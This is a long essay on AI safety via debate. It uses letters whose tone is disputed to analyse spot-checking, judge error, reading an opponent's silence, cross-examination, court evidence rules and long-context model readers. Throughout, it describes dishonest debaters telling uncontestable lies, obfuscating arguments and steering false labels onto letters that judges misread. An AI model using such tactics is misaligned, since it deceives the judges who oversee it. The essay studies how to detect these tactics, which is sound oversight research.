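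If she labels only 31 letters cold, a single false label may make the claim false. One draw then finds that label about 3% of the time, and ten independent draws all miss it 72% of the time. The judge should refuse this argument as too sensitive. The table gives the cases in between, assuming the judge reads every letter correctly and the list has just enough false labels to make the claim false.

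| Letters labelled cold | False labels needed | Sensitivity | Letters to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 2 | 5 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 40 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 35 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| 33 | 3 | 11 | 21 |
| 31 | 1 | 31 | 30 |

The designer has to choose a limit. With a limit of 4, any debater who labels fewer than 40 letters cold is refused. A liar who knows this will label exactly 40, because that number requires the smallest share of false labels. A debater with 41 letters that really are cold can comfortably defend her claim, at a sensitivity of 3.7.

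A debater whose archive has 33 cold letters can't defend her claim under this limit, even though it is true. She loses in the protocol, which makes sense as a training rule because it encourages her to look for sturdier arguments. A judge who has to record a verdict on the claim should leave it undecided. The debater could also make the weaker claim that at least 25 of the letters are cold. Overturning that would take 9 false labels among her 33, which gives a sensitivity of 3.7, within the limit.

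Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue in *How to Avoid Debate* that a judge often doesn't need an opposing debater. They point out that debate relies on two equally able models, one of which is truthful, and they design procedures in which the judge questions a single prover. The judge can spot-check the answers if the conclusion would hold even with a small share of them wrong. If the conclusion depends on every answer, the judge has to check each one, and no such procedure can be efficient in general.

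This seems right for a plain list of labels. Software can calculate the sensitivity and draw the letters once the debater has handed in all her labels. But Chen and colleagues need the whole computation to be fixed at the start, whereas Alice can decide how to split a claim as the debate proceeds. An opponent who knows the text can also object to the rule that connects the labels to the claim, and no draw of letters would test that rule.

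### A judge who sometimes misreads

Judges make mistakes, so a rule that rejects the list at the first letter the judge reads as "not cold" will often reject an accurate list. If a judge misreads 10% of letters, a completely accurate list passes ten draws only 35% of the time. The judge has to allow a few readings of "not cold" and reject the list only when there are too many.

In a large archive with the same proportions, the debater labels two thirds of the letters cold, and software draws 20 of these. If her list is accurate, each reading has a 10% chance of coming out "not cold". If a quarter of her labels are false, the chance is 30%, because nine tenths of the false labels and a tenth of the true ones lead to that reading. If the judge rejects the list at 5 or more such readings, he will reject an accurate list about 4% of the time and accept the false one about 24% of the time. Rejecting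 at 4 or more changes these figures to 13% and 11%.

With rejection at 5, precision is 80% if half of the lists are accurate, but only 31% if one in ten is.

Drawing more letters reduces both errors. With 50 draws and rejection at 10 or more "not cold" readings, an accurate list is rejected 2.5% of the time and the false one is accepted 4% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. With three independent judges for each of 20 letters, and rejection at 3 or more majority readings of "not cold", the error rates are about 2% and 7%. This takes 60 readings, which would usually be better used on new letters unless letters are scarce.

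When the judge may misread some letters, software should draw the letters for this test, because a dishonest debater will pick the ones that are easiest to misread, such as a cold letter that opens with a joke. If the judge were always right, an honest debater could safely let her opponent choose.

None of these figures hold if the mistakes all go the same way. If a judge reads every short letter as cold, he will confirm false "cold" labels on short letters no matter how many the software draws, and a dishonest debater will put her false labels on those letters. In a comment under the post on prover-estimator debate, Irving accepts that such systematic bias can defeat the method, since even a complete check of every part would then give the wrong answer. Before the debate, a designer can test for this bias by giving judges letters whose tone several careful readers have already agreed on,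 including short warm ones.

### What separate letters don't show

Some features of an archive are visible only when letters are compared. For example, the sister might end every letter with the same affectionate sentence, word for word. A judge who reads one letter will call it warm, while anyone who reads ten will notice that she is copying the sentence out. Sampling more letters doesn't help if a different judge reads each one, because none of them can see the repetition.

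A trend is easier to judge, because the debater can turn it into claims about pairs. To test whether the letters grew colder, software can pick one early and one late letter, and a judge who doesn't know the dates can say which is colder. Suppose the late letter is colder in 80% of pairs if the claim is true and in 50% if there is no trend. If the judge accepts the claim when the late letter is colder in at least 14 of 20 pairs, a true claim passes 91% of the time and a false one about 6%. This method doubles the reading, and the pairs shouldn't share letters, so it works best in a large archive.

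Random draws are unlikely to find a single pair of letters that matter only when read together. Suppose the sister writes in letter 8 that she has no money to lend, and in letter 47 mentions a house she bought the month she wrote letter 8. A judge who reads 20 of the 60 letters at random has an 11% chance of seeing both. If software draws pairs instead, each draw has a 1 in 1,770 chance of being this pair. Someone who has read the whole archive has to notice the two letters and put them side by side.

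## Accepting a claim because the opponent could have contested it

Suppose the debater says that the sister ends all sixty letters with the same sentence. The judge has seen two of the letters. The opponent has all sixty and would win the point by quoting one that ends differently, but he moves on without contesting the claim. The judge now has some reason to believe the debater, even though the debater hasn't quoted anything.

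Michael and colleagues think this kind of inference helps explain why their judges did better in debates than in consultancies, although consultants revealed more of the story. They hypothesize that a consultant has to rely on evidence because nobody checks his claims, whereas a claim in a debate becomes more reliable when the opponent fails to refute it. They didn't test this, and the judges may have learned just as much from the claims that opponents did refute.

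Their debates between copies of GPT-4 fit the hypothesis loosely. Judges rated GPT-4 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with the other side's arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters, and they were no more accurate in its debates than in its consultancies. If a debater rarely answers its opponent's arguments, a judge learns little when it leaves one claim unanswered. But GPT-4 also quoted much less than the human debaters did, which could explain the result equally well.

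### When silence is informative

The inference has four premises: the opponent knows the text, wants to win, can express his objection in the permitted form, and has time to make it. Let $c$ be the chance that he contests a statement if it is false, and $f$ the chance that he contests it if it is true. If he lets it stand, the odds that it is true change as follows:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-f}{1-c}$$

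For the opponent to contest a false statement, all four premises have to hold. If each holds 90% of the time, independently, the chance $c$ that he contests a false statement is about 66%. If the chance $f$ that he contests a true one is 10%, his silence raises the probability that the statement is true from 50% to 72%. If each premise holds 98% of the time, silence raises it to 92%. So a judge who wants to be 90% sure needs all four premises to be nearly certain.

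Even these figures hold only if the debater doesn't know when her opponent will fail to object. If she tells only the lies he can't contest, $c$ is zero for those lies and his silence is no evidence that her claims are true.

An opponent may not know the text as well as the judge supposes. In one of the New York debates, the honest debater misread part of the story. Michael and colleagues suggest giving both sides to the same model, which would remove differences in skill, but two copies of a model may also share a misreading. If both take a family joke for an insult, neither will correct the other. In an interview with the AI safety podcaster Daniel Filan, Beth Barnes describes a related problem with knowledge a model gained in training. The model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked on thousands of examples, but neither debater can retrieve those examples to check it. An opponent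 therefore needs the letters in front of him, even if he met them in training. Even then, if an argument is obfuscated, he may be sure that its claim is false but unable to find the flaw.

An opponent who wants to win may have no reason to object to a false claim if both sides' answers depend on it. Suppose the question is why the sister disliked her brother, and one debater says it was over a will and the other says it was over his marriage. Both answers assume that she disliked him, so neither debater has a reason to mention that the siblings' letters are affectionate. Of the debates that judges got wrong, Michael and colleagues tagged 13% as having a bad question, meaning one with a false presupposition or a plainly wrong official answer. They don't report how often the debaters noticed a false presupposition and didn't mention it.

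Rules about the form of a rebuttal can also keep an opponent from contesting a claim. Some rebuttals don't fit into a quotation, as with the film banned in China, and some don't fit into a short paragraph either. In a physics debate at OpenAI, a dishonest debater argued that an iceberg with air trapped inside it would sink lower when the air escaped, displace more water and make the tub overflow. She used "the iceberg" to mean the ice with its air in one step and the ice alone in another. The honest debater saw the trick, but explaining it within the character limit didn't reliably work.

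Lack of time is the easiest of these failures to prevent. In the New York experiment, debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's, so judges who stopped after one round heard no reply from either side. This happened in a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and ended the debate immediately, so nobody could answer the argument that had changed the judge's mind. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations. There will still be a last speech, however, and a judge should not treat the opponent's silence as support for any claim that first appears in it.

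Honest debaters sometimes don't respond to the other side even when they have the chance. This happened in 21% of the debates that judges got wrong, which is only about five debates. The team didn't tag the debates that judges got right, so nobody knows how often silence misled a judge overall.

### Conceded objections in the OpenAI debates

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), describe rules that make agreement explicit. They had tried questions about texts, with a judge who saw only limited quotations, but settled on short physics problems because the concepts confuse judges more. A round went like this:

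1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It has two to four supporting claims and at most 250 characters.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters in total.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to her own argument. If she concedes one, it becomes part of her argument.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.

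The judge decides once the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds or no objection is left in dispute. If the debaters have conceded every objection before the limit, the judge is supposed to assume that debating any conceded objection would more likely than not have shown it to be valid, and that nobody could make an obvious and convincing objection to the remaining claims.

The judge also assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest. A debater caught lying therefore loses, and anything both debaters agree on counts as true. Barnes and colleagues accept that this assumption may be false, but argue that the best strategy is the same either way. If honesty beats every kind of lying against an honest opponent, honesty is the best strategy, however the judge would treat two liars. They are less sure about training, where a model that lies a little may get no more reward than one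 that lies a lot.

That defence works for a rule meant to shape how debaters behave in the long run. It is much weaker for someone who needs a verdict on one archive, because both debaters may be wrong. In the interview, Barnes says that a transcript shouldn't necessarily convince the judge on its own, since it is convincing only if the unchallenged answers are correct. Michael and colleagues didn't tell their judges to penalise every exposed lie as heavily as possible, partly because honest debaters make mistakes. At least one honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

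Barnes and colleagues were also unsure how much a judge should infer from an objection that nobody made, one that the other side conceded, or one that it challenged. They were fairly sure that their own instructions got this wrong. The problem is circular, because what a judge should infer from a concession depends on why debaters concede, and debaters decide whether to concede by predicting what the judge will infer.

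For example, suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning when her opponent raises a false objection. If she concedes it, her chance drops to 88%. If she challenges it, the outcome of the whole debate depends on that objection, and her chance drops to 85% because the point is hard to explain. She does better by conceding, and the judge then assumes that the false objection was probably valid.

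An opponent who objects to nearly everything causes a different problem. If he contests 90% of false statements and 80% of true ones, his silence only doubles the odds that a statement is true. In the interview, Barnes describes a small deduction from a debater's score for choosing which dispute to pursue. An honest debater who has found a real mistake regains the lost points by winning, while a dishonest one who keeps attacking true statements never does. If a deduction like this cut objections to true statements to 10% and left objections to false ones at 90%, silence would multiply the odds by nine. The deduction has to stay small, though, or an honest opponent may not contest a false claim that is hard to refute.

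### Making a debater say what "cold" means

An opponent can't usefully agree or disagree with "the letters are cold" until he knows what the debater means by "cold". Suppose she argues that a woman's letters to her brother are cold, that a sister who writes cold letters dislikes her brother, and therefore that this woman disliked hers. If he disputes the first premise, she says that by "cold" she meant brief and formal, which the letters are. If he disputes the second, she says that she meant deliberately unkind, which would suggest dislike. But no single meaning of "cold" makes both premises true.

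Asking her directly may not help, since she can see where the question is leading. In cross-examination, the opponent instead questions a copy of the debater, saved just after she wrote the sentence. He might ask, "Is a short, polite letter about the garden cold?" The copy doesn't know which step he plans to attack. If it answers yes, he attacks the second step, because a short letter about a garden doesn't show dislike. If it answers no, he attacks the first, because many of the letters are short, polite and about the garden. If different copies give different answers, he can show the judge the contradiction.

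For a word like "cold", asking about particular letters usually works better than asking for a definition. The debater may recognise a cold letter without being able to state a rule, and even an honest debater's definition will be vague about borderline cases. If copies of her all label every letter the same way, she has in effect committed herself to a table of sixty labels, and the judge needs to see only the label that the opponent disputes. The mathematical argument for cross-examination uses the same idea. With debaters of unlimited ability, cross-examination extends debate from problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory (PSPACE) to problems whose solutions may be exponentially long (NEXP).

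Barnes and colleagues limited each question and answer to 200 characters and kept them outside the main debate, so the judge spent no time on them unless a debater quoted them. A debater could ask copies of the opponent the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. Allowing that choice seems too generous. If an honest debater's copies give the same answer 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will differ, and her opponent can present that answer as her view. The judge should see all ten answers.

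A copy can also be evasive, for instance by saying that it isn't really correct to call any letter cold or warm. Barnes and colleagues would then let the opponent show this reply whenever the debater relies on the letters being cold. They report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, though they expected that some mix of evasion and inconsistency might defeat it. They also suspected that the game has no stable best strategy, because a debater wants her answers to match her copies' answers but surprise her opponent.

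Nobody can save a copy of a person, so two substitutes have been proposed. In the first, if a debater gives an unexpected answer, the debate returns to the relevant round and restarts with that answer held fixed. In the second, each debater has a partner who leaves the room and later answers the same question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. The other team wins if it can tell the partner's answer from the debater's. The version with partners had not been tested, and a blind guess would be right half the time, so a team that expects to lose has a strong incentive to guess. It is simpler to have people label a few borderline letters before the opponent says what he will attack.

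### Silence in court

American courts sometimes treat a party's silence as agreement, but they first ask whether silence would mean anything in the circumstances. According to the drafting committee's note on the federal rule, quoted in *United States v. Herman*, the theory is that a person would protest an untrue statement made in his presence. Applying it requires assessing how people would probably behave. In *United States v. McKinney* (1983), the Ninth Circuit repeated that the trial judge must decide whether an innocent defendant would normally have responded, and must do so before the jury hears about the silence. New York State Courts' *8.05 Admission by Adopted Statement* adds that an evasive answer can count as silence.

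Civil courts also have a more formal procedure that is a better model for debate. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 36. Requests for Admission* (2002), one party can send the other a list of statements and ask it to admit them. The list must set out each statement separately, and any statement the other party doesn't answer within 30 days counts as admitted. Under the later wording in the Legal Information Institute's *Rule 36. Requests for Admission* (2018), an admission settles the matter unless the court allows the party to withdraw it. If an answer doesn't comply with the rule, the court can treat the statement as admitted or order a better answer.

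This makes silence much easier to interpret, because the other party knows which statements need an answer, when the answer is due and what happens if they don't give one. In a free debate, the opponent may not realise that the judge has taken a passing remark as a claim.

### Summaries, illustrations and impressions in court

Courts also handle records too large for a jury to read. The Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content* lets a party prove their contents with a summary, chart or calculation. The other parties must be able to examine or copy the originals at a reasonable time and place, and the court can order the party offering the summary to produce the originals. The drafting committee says that such a chart will often be the only evidence the jury examines about a large set of documents. A judge in a debate about sixty letters is in a similar position to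 that jury.

In April 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) adopted an amended Rule 1006 and a new Rule 107, both in force since 1 December 2024. Some courts had told juries that a summary of this kind was not evidence, and some had refused to admit one unless the originals were also in evidence. The amended rule makes clear that the summary is evidence whether or not the originals have been admitted. Crushendo's *FRE 1006 Summaries*, a bar exam study guide, describes the same rule as current in November 2026.

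The committee notes that a court may still exclude an inaccurate or argumentative summary if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs the summary's value. A table showing which letters mention the brother's children would be fairly safe, but the same table would be harder to defend if it were headed "Evidence of her contempt".

*Rule 107. Illustrative Aids*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, covers material that only helps a jury understand the evidence or the argument. The court weighs how much the aid helps against the danger that it will mislead. An aid is not evidence, and it stays out of the jury room unless all parties consent or the court finds good cause. The committee worried that jurors might mistake an aid for proof, and noted that many courts require advance notice because a complicated aid can surprise the other side.

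Debates need the same distinction. If the debater writes that the letters read like notices from a bank, she helps the judge imagine their tone, but she hasn't made a claim that anyone can check. An opponent limited to 250 characters shouldn't have to use them to dispute the comparison, and the judge shouldn't treat his silence as evidence for it.

The Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 701. Opinion Testimony by Lay Witnesses*, which the 2024 order left unchanged, covers impressions. A witness who isn't testifying as an expert may give an opinion if it is rationally based on what she perceived, helps the jury and doesn't rest on specialised knowledge. *§ 23.03 Opinion Rule* gives the example "The floor was slippery", which is hard to convey in any other way, and describes Rule 701 as a preference for concrete testimony where a witness can provide it. The drafting committee expected the opposing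 sides to do much of the limiting of vague opinions themselves, since a detailed account is more convincing than a broad assertion and cross-examination can expose weak testimony. It wanted courts to exclude assertions that do little more than take sides.

"The letters are cold" resembles "the floor was slippery", but the witness in court was there, whereas the debater has only read about what happened. *The Boundaries of Lay Opinion Testimony* describes a split among federal appeals courts over opinions based on reviewing the record, and objects to such opinions because the jury can and should review the record itself. The objection is weaker in a debate, where the judge can't do that, but Rule 1006 is still the closer match because it requires the debater to set out what is in the letters and gives her opponent the means to check.

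### Safeguards for AI debaters

Open originals, separately numbered statements and advance notice carry over to AI debaters almost unchanged. They often take less time, since a model can search sixty letters in seconds. The 2024 amendments also changed the rule on inconsistent statements, so that in most cases the other side must now give a witness the chance to explain or deny an earlier statement before bringing in outside evidence of it. Cross-examination in AI debate should include the same step, because two answers about "cold" may differ only in wording.

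The theory behind relying on silence carries over less well to models, because it depends on how people behave when someone accuses them. A model trained to be agreeable may let a false statement pass that almost any defendant would deny. Rather than assume that a model will protest, a designer can give it statements known to be false and count how many it contests. The result estimates $c$ for that model and that kind of statement.

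Penalties depend even more on the people involved. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and a lawyer who misleads the court can lose the right to practise. A model has no career to protect, so the closest equivalent is a lower score during training. That can influence how the model behaves later, but after training the model no longer risks a penalty in any particular debate.

Courts are also far from perfect at finding the truth. Michael and colleagues list common criticisms of adversarial trials, including unequal skill and resources, high costs, and lawyers who withhold evidence to surprise the other side. Using the same model for both sides and sharing the full text in advance would address some of these problems. They consider it an open question whether weighing two hostile accounts ultimately leads to the truth.

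### A procedure for recording agreement

The following procedure replaces silence with an explicit answer where possible. In this example, the debater wants the judge to accept that most of the letters are cold.

1. **State the claim.** The debater writes each statement separately, such as "At least 31 of the 60 letters are cold". Anything she wants to infer from it, such as dislike, is another statement with its own number.
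2. **Define its terms.** She says what counts as cold before the opponent reveals what he will attack. He can then test the definition on letters of his choice, using saved copies if she is a model. The record includes all the answers, and she may explain any that seem to conflict.
3. **Give the opponent the full text.** He also needs enough time to read it, and a way to search it. For every statement, he must answer "agree", "disagree" or "cannot tell". Without the third option, an opponent who doesn't know looks the same as one who agrees.
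4. **Allow rebuttals in prose as well as quotations.** He might write, "Letters 5, 12 and 30 use the same insult as a pet name, so it isn't hostile." The judge can check this by reading three letters. If the debater adds anything new in her reply, the opponent gets another turn.
5. **Record what he conceded.** Each entry gives the exact statement, the definition in force and the opponent's answer. It also notes whether he stood to gain by disagreeing.

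When the opponent agrees to a statement, the judge can accept it if disagreeing would have helped the opponent and tests have shown that he usually contests false statements of that kind. If the opponent answers "cannot tell", or if both sides need the statement to be true, the judge should leave it undecided or look for other evidence. If the opponent disagrees, the judge can examine the letters or labels in dispute.

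A concession should apply only to the dispute in which the opponent made it. He may have agreed that 41 letters are cold because the debater had defined "cold" as showing at least three of four signs, and because he planned to argue that the sister wrote to everyone that way. Someone who later reads only "agreed: the letters are cold" could easily take it as an admission that the sister disliked her brother. The opponent should also be able to reopen a concession, as in court, for example if he discovers that he misread a letter.

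## Using a reader of the whole text as evidence

Some impressions don't divide well into parts. A careful reader may be sure that the letters are cold, yet feel that the four yes-or-no questions miss most of what makes them cold and be unable to think of better ones. If the opponent disagrees, the judge could ask a whole-text reader, a person or model with no side in the debate, to read all sixty letters and report an overall judgment.

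How much a judge should rely on that report depends on the reader's record. Suppose the reader has called 80% of true claims true and 80% of false claims false on similar archives. It then answers "true" four times as often for a true claim as for a false one, so a judge who starts at 50% should move to 80% when it answers "true". To reach the 90% in the definition of non-quotable evidence from this report alone, the judge would need a reader that is right 90% of the time.

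### Models as readers of novels in 2024

*FABLES*, Kim and colleagues' study of model-written book summaries, also examined what the summaries left out. The false claims it studied were errors the models happened to make in writing the summaries.

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, built a harder test called NoCha. People who had read a novel wrote pairs of claims about it, one true and one false, that differed as little as possible. The set has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024 so that models were unlikely to have been trained on them. In one pair on the NoCha website, the claims differ on whether a character can work out which portal a key opens. She can't, because the "key" is really the cure for a poison.

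Each model read a whole book and judged one claim at a time. The claims came in pairs, one true and one false, and a model got credit for a pair only if it judged both claims correctly. Calling every claim true would get half the claims right but none of the pairs, while random guessing would get 25% of the pairs. The best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of pairs and about 77% of single claims right. Other people who had read the same books checked 152 of the claims and agreed with the official answer on 148.

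Models did worst on the claims where a judge would most want a reader of the whole text. For 121 pairs, readers also noted how much of the book was needed to decide. Nearly half required reasoning over the whole book, and the commercial models got 41.6% of those right, compared with 59.8% of the pairs that one or two sentences could settle.

Some models also leaned towards one answer. Claude 3 Opus recognised 82.2% of true claims but only 64.7% of false ones, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 55.3% of true claims and 83.5% of false ones. A judge who gives a claim a 50% chance of being true should raise that to 70% if Claude 3 Opus calls it true, but to 77% if Claude 3.5 Sonnet does, even though Claude 3 Opus was right more often overall. A verdict of "false" is stronger evidence when it comes from Claude 3 Opus. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, so a designer should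 measure a reader on true and false claims separately.

The explanations were less reliable than the verdicts. Among claims that models had judged correctly, Karpinska and colleagues found mistakes in 16.9% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations and 65.9% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. GPT-4o once supported a correct verdict with a passage in which a man grabs the heroine by the neck, but the book contains no such event. Software that checks quotations against the book would have caught this, but it can't catch an explanation that misdescribes the plot without quoting it. A judge should therefore base confidence in a reader on its track record rather than on how convincing its reasons sound.

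### Newer models and longer texts

Judging "Most of the letters are cold" also requires a reader to keep count. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests this in two ways. In Oolong-synth, models read a long text made of many short, easily classified items and answer questions such as which label is most common or whether a label became more common after a certain date. In Oolong-real, they answer questions about dice rolls and spells in transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show, which are much harder to split into separate items. At 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, most models scored below 50%. They could label the items well enough, but had trouble finding the relevant ones and combining the results.

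Scores have risen since, especially when the model doesn't read everything at once. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), GPT-5 scored 59.2% on Oolong-synth when given the full text and 81.4% when it could delegate parts of the work to copies of itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.8% with the same delegation. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) says frontier models still haven't saturated the benchmark, and that direct reading starts to get worse at about 40,000 tokens. The sixty letters come to a little over 20,000 tokens, so a current model can probably read them all at once. For an archive ten times the size, it would be better to have the model label each letter and have software count the labels.

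Splitting up the text could hide evidence that appears only when two letters are compared, such as the sister's claim to have no money and her purchase of a house that month. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar task, in which 15 of 700 memos contradict something that other memos jointly imply, and the model must name exactly those 15. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 44% of the time by reading the memos directly. With tools for searching files and running scripts, it succeeded every time, at half the cost. But on another task, finding everyone in a set of documents who meets several conditions, the same tools reduced its accuracy from 58% to 42%. A model's accuracy with one set of tools is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy with another.

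Most of these tasks have exact answers, and models score lower on tests that are closer to a judgment about a novel or a conversation. In *SagaScale* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.6% of questions about novels correctly with the full text, but only 50.1% or 60.6% with retrieved passages, depending on the retrieval method. This gap is a good reason to use a reader of the whole text. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models notice errors in summaries of novels. At 100,000 tokens, GPT-5.2-chat had a balanced accuracy of 74%, the average of its success rates on faithful and on faulty material. For online discussion threads, *LongSocialBench* (2026) reports an average of 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, rising to 66.7% when it reasoned step by step.

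Newer models would probably do better, and none of these tests involves judging whether letters are cold. But every score in the last paragraph is below 90%, so a designer shouldn't assume that a model's reading of tone is enough to settle a claim.

### What a score of 83.8% measures

The study of Czech court decisions uses a more modest whole-text reader, a classifier that Koref and colleagues trained on their dataset, MADON, to predict whether experts had labelled a decision formalistic. One model removes the paragraphs without legal arguments, about 85% of the text. A second sorts the remaining arguments into the eight types, and a small neural network predicts the label from how often each type occurs.

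The classifier scored 83.8%, which is easy to misread as the share of decisions it got right. It is a balanced F1 score. For each label, let $P$ be the classifier's precision and $R$ its recall. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

For "formalistic", $P$ was 81.8% and $R$ was 96.1%, which gives 88.3%. For "non-formalistic", they were 92.6% and 69.4%, which gives 79.2%. The average is 83.8%.

A judge needs to know the rates behind this average. The classifier found nearly all the formalistic decisions but also mislabeled about three in ten of the others as formalistic. If half the disputed decisions are formalistic, the label "formalistic" is right about 76% of the time and "non-formalistic" about 95%. The classifier's mistakes therefore help a debater who wants the label "formalistic" much more often than one who wants "non-formalistic".

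These results come from only 29 test decisions, of which the classifier got about 25 right. Its true accuracy could be between about 69% and 95%. The best model that read decisions directly, without sorting the arguments first, scored 82.2%, and one decision more or less would be enough to reverse their ranking.

When the network received the experts' labels for the arguments, its score rose to 91.7%, so much of the classifier's error probably came from mislabelled arguments. The score also shows that the mix of arguments predicts the overall label well, even though counts mislead in some decisions. This is partly because the annotators considered the frequency of arguments when they chose the overall label. And since they often disagreed before they settled on one, the score measures agreement with this team's final view of formalism, which other legal scholars might not share.

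### "It works, but I don't know why"

The classifier can at least show which arguments it counted. A language model that judges the letters to be cold may be drawing on millions of letters, novels and messages from its training, and may be unable to identify what in them led to that judgment.

Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI didn't expect debate to handle this kind of knowledge. They had trouble with a question about the strange behaviour of slinkies, because videos showed clearly what happens but none of their debaters could find a good explanation. After that, they tried to avoid questions where a debater could say only that something works, but not why.

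Barnes points out in her interview with Filan that neither debater can retrieve the training examples behind a rule of thumb. In principle, the debaters could argue over how well the rule had worked on each half of the data, then split the disputed half again, but going through the data for every such question would take far too long.

She mentions an idea of Christiano's, imitative generalization, as a possible answer. The aim is to put what the model learned from the data into notes that people can read and use. Applied to the letters, it would start with other letters $x_1, \dots, x_m$ whose tones $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are known. A search then looks for the notes $z$ that maximise

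$$\log P(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, z).$$

Here $P(z)$ is how plausible people find the notes, and $P(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ is the probability that people would give the correct tone if they relied on the notes. In practice, models would learn to imitate both judgments, since people couldn't make enough of them by hand. People then use the best notes to judge new letters, and another model learns to imitate their judgments.

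Barnes illustrates the first term with photographs of dogs. If every husky in the training photographs stands on snow, the rule "white at the bottom means husky" fits them as well as "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf". People would find the first rule absurd, so the search would select the second, which also works for huskies on grass. With letters, the search might select a note about passing over the other person's news instead of the rule "short letters are cold".

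Barnes calls this more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Good notes may be too long for anyone to use, and searching over every possible text would be very hard. Some of what a model has learned may be impossible to put into words, just as people who recognise a breed at a glance can't always describe it. The notes could instead include parts of a neural network, each labelled with what it detects, but then someone has to make sure the labels are true. People may also be bad at judging how plausible a long set of notes is.

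A reader whose accuracy has been measured avoids most of these difficulties, because the judge only needs to know how often it has been right. But without notes, nobody can tell whether it relies on an incidental feature, like the snow. If the cold letters in the test archives happen to be short, a reader that treats every short letter as cold will score very well in testing and then misjudge a sister's short, affectionate letters.

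### Choosing among five readers

Now suppose the debater can consult five readers, each right 80% of the time with independent errors, and choose one report to show the judge. If her claim is false, the chance that at least one reader wrongly supports it is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. If her claim is true, she will almost certainly find a reader that agrees.

In general, if each of $n$ readers is right with probability $r$, a favourable report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

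$$\frac{1-(1-r)^n}{1-r^n}.$$

The table shows what this does to a judge who starts at 50%, with $r$ at 80%.

| Readers she can choose from | Chance that one supports a false claim | Probability the claim is true, given one favourable report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

A judge who doesn't know about the other four reports will give the claim an 80% probability when he should give it 60%. Letting the opponent choose a reader too doesn't solve the problem. The five readers disagree about 67% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and each side can then find one who supports it.

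A debater can get a similar choice of answers from a single model by asking it the same question in five wordings. Running the model five times also provides this choice, to the extent that its answers vary.

### Naming the reader first

The simplest safeguard is to name the reader before anyone runs it on the disputed text. The debater should commit to the exact claim before the reader is named. Otherwise, she could privately test several claims on the same model and make only those it accepts, and its agreement would then be no evidence for them. It is safer still to fix the wording of the question and then have software draw the reader at random from a list of tested ones.

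The reader should get the full text and the claim but not the debaters' speeches, since a persuasive speech could mislead the reader as easily as it could mislead the judge. If passages from the debate would help the reader search, it can treat them as hints. In *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG*, the checker that reviews a verdict based on one passage gets that passage as a hint but has to find its evidence again in the full text.

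Whoever runs the readers should also report every reading, including refusals and answers that break off, because someone who quietly reruns the model until it gives the desired answer has again chosen among several readers. Readings without an answer can be common. Bertsch and colleagues found that 56.3% of the DeepSeek-R1 outputs they examined on Oolong-synth contained no answer.

Having five reports becomes an advantage if the judge sees them all. The majority of five independent readers is right 94% of the time, and when all five agree, the odds change by a factor of $4^5$, or 1,024. But that figure depends heavily on independence. Suppose each reader is still right 80% of the time overall, but one archive in ten misleads every reader, perhaps because of a family joke, and the readers err independently on the rest. Five matching reports then change the odds by a factor of only about 5,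 and a judge who started at 50% confidence should move only to 83%.

A designer can measure how much the readers' errors overlap by giving them all the same test claims. If two readers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4% of claims. If both are wrong on 15%, the second adds little. It is also worth comparing the readers with the debaters this way, because a reader that is another copy of the debaters' model will probably share their misreadings. A dishonest debater can also guess which false claims such a reader will accept by noticing which ones look true to her.

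Combining different readers helps only if they are accurate enough. In *LongNovel*, a vote of three models from different companies had a balanced accuracy of 82% at 100,000 tokens. GPT-5.2-chat, one of the three, had 74% on its own, though the uncertainty on that figure runs from 65% to 82%. *SciTrue* (2026) tried a similar combination on claims about scientific papers. Its three strongest models together got 72.2% of pairs right, but all eight available models together got only 66.2%, because the weaker ones added mistakes and no useful variety.

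### Testing the reader on similar texts

The test claims should come from texts like the disputed one, because accuracy can vary by genre. In NoCha, the commercial models got 56.4% of pairs right for historical fiction but 38.8% for fantasy and other speculative novels. For the letters, a designer would need other family archives, ideally from the same period, whose tone several careful readers have agreed on. The archives should be ones the model is unlikely to have seen in training, and should include short warm letters and long cold ones.

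A test also needs enough claims. A reader that gets 20 out of 25 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 61% to 91%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. If wrongly accepting a claim would do serious harm, the judge should use the lower end of the range. He needs separate rates for true and false claims, so he needs about 100 of each.

Scoring in pairs, as in NoCha, exposes a reader that leans towards one answer, but the reader mustn't know which claims form a pair. In *SciTrue*, the system got 93.5% of pairs right once it could use the fact that each pair had one true claim and one false one. A judge with a single claim about the letters can't use that shortcut, so a record that depends on it would make the reader look far better than it is.

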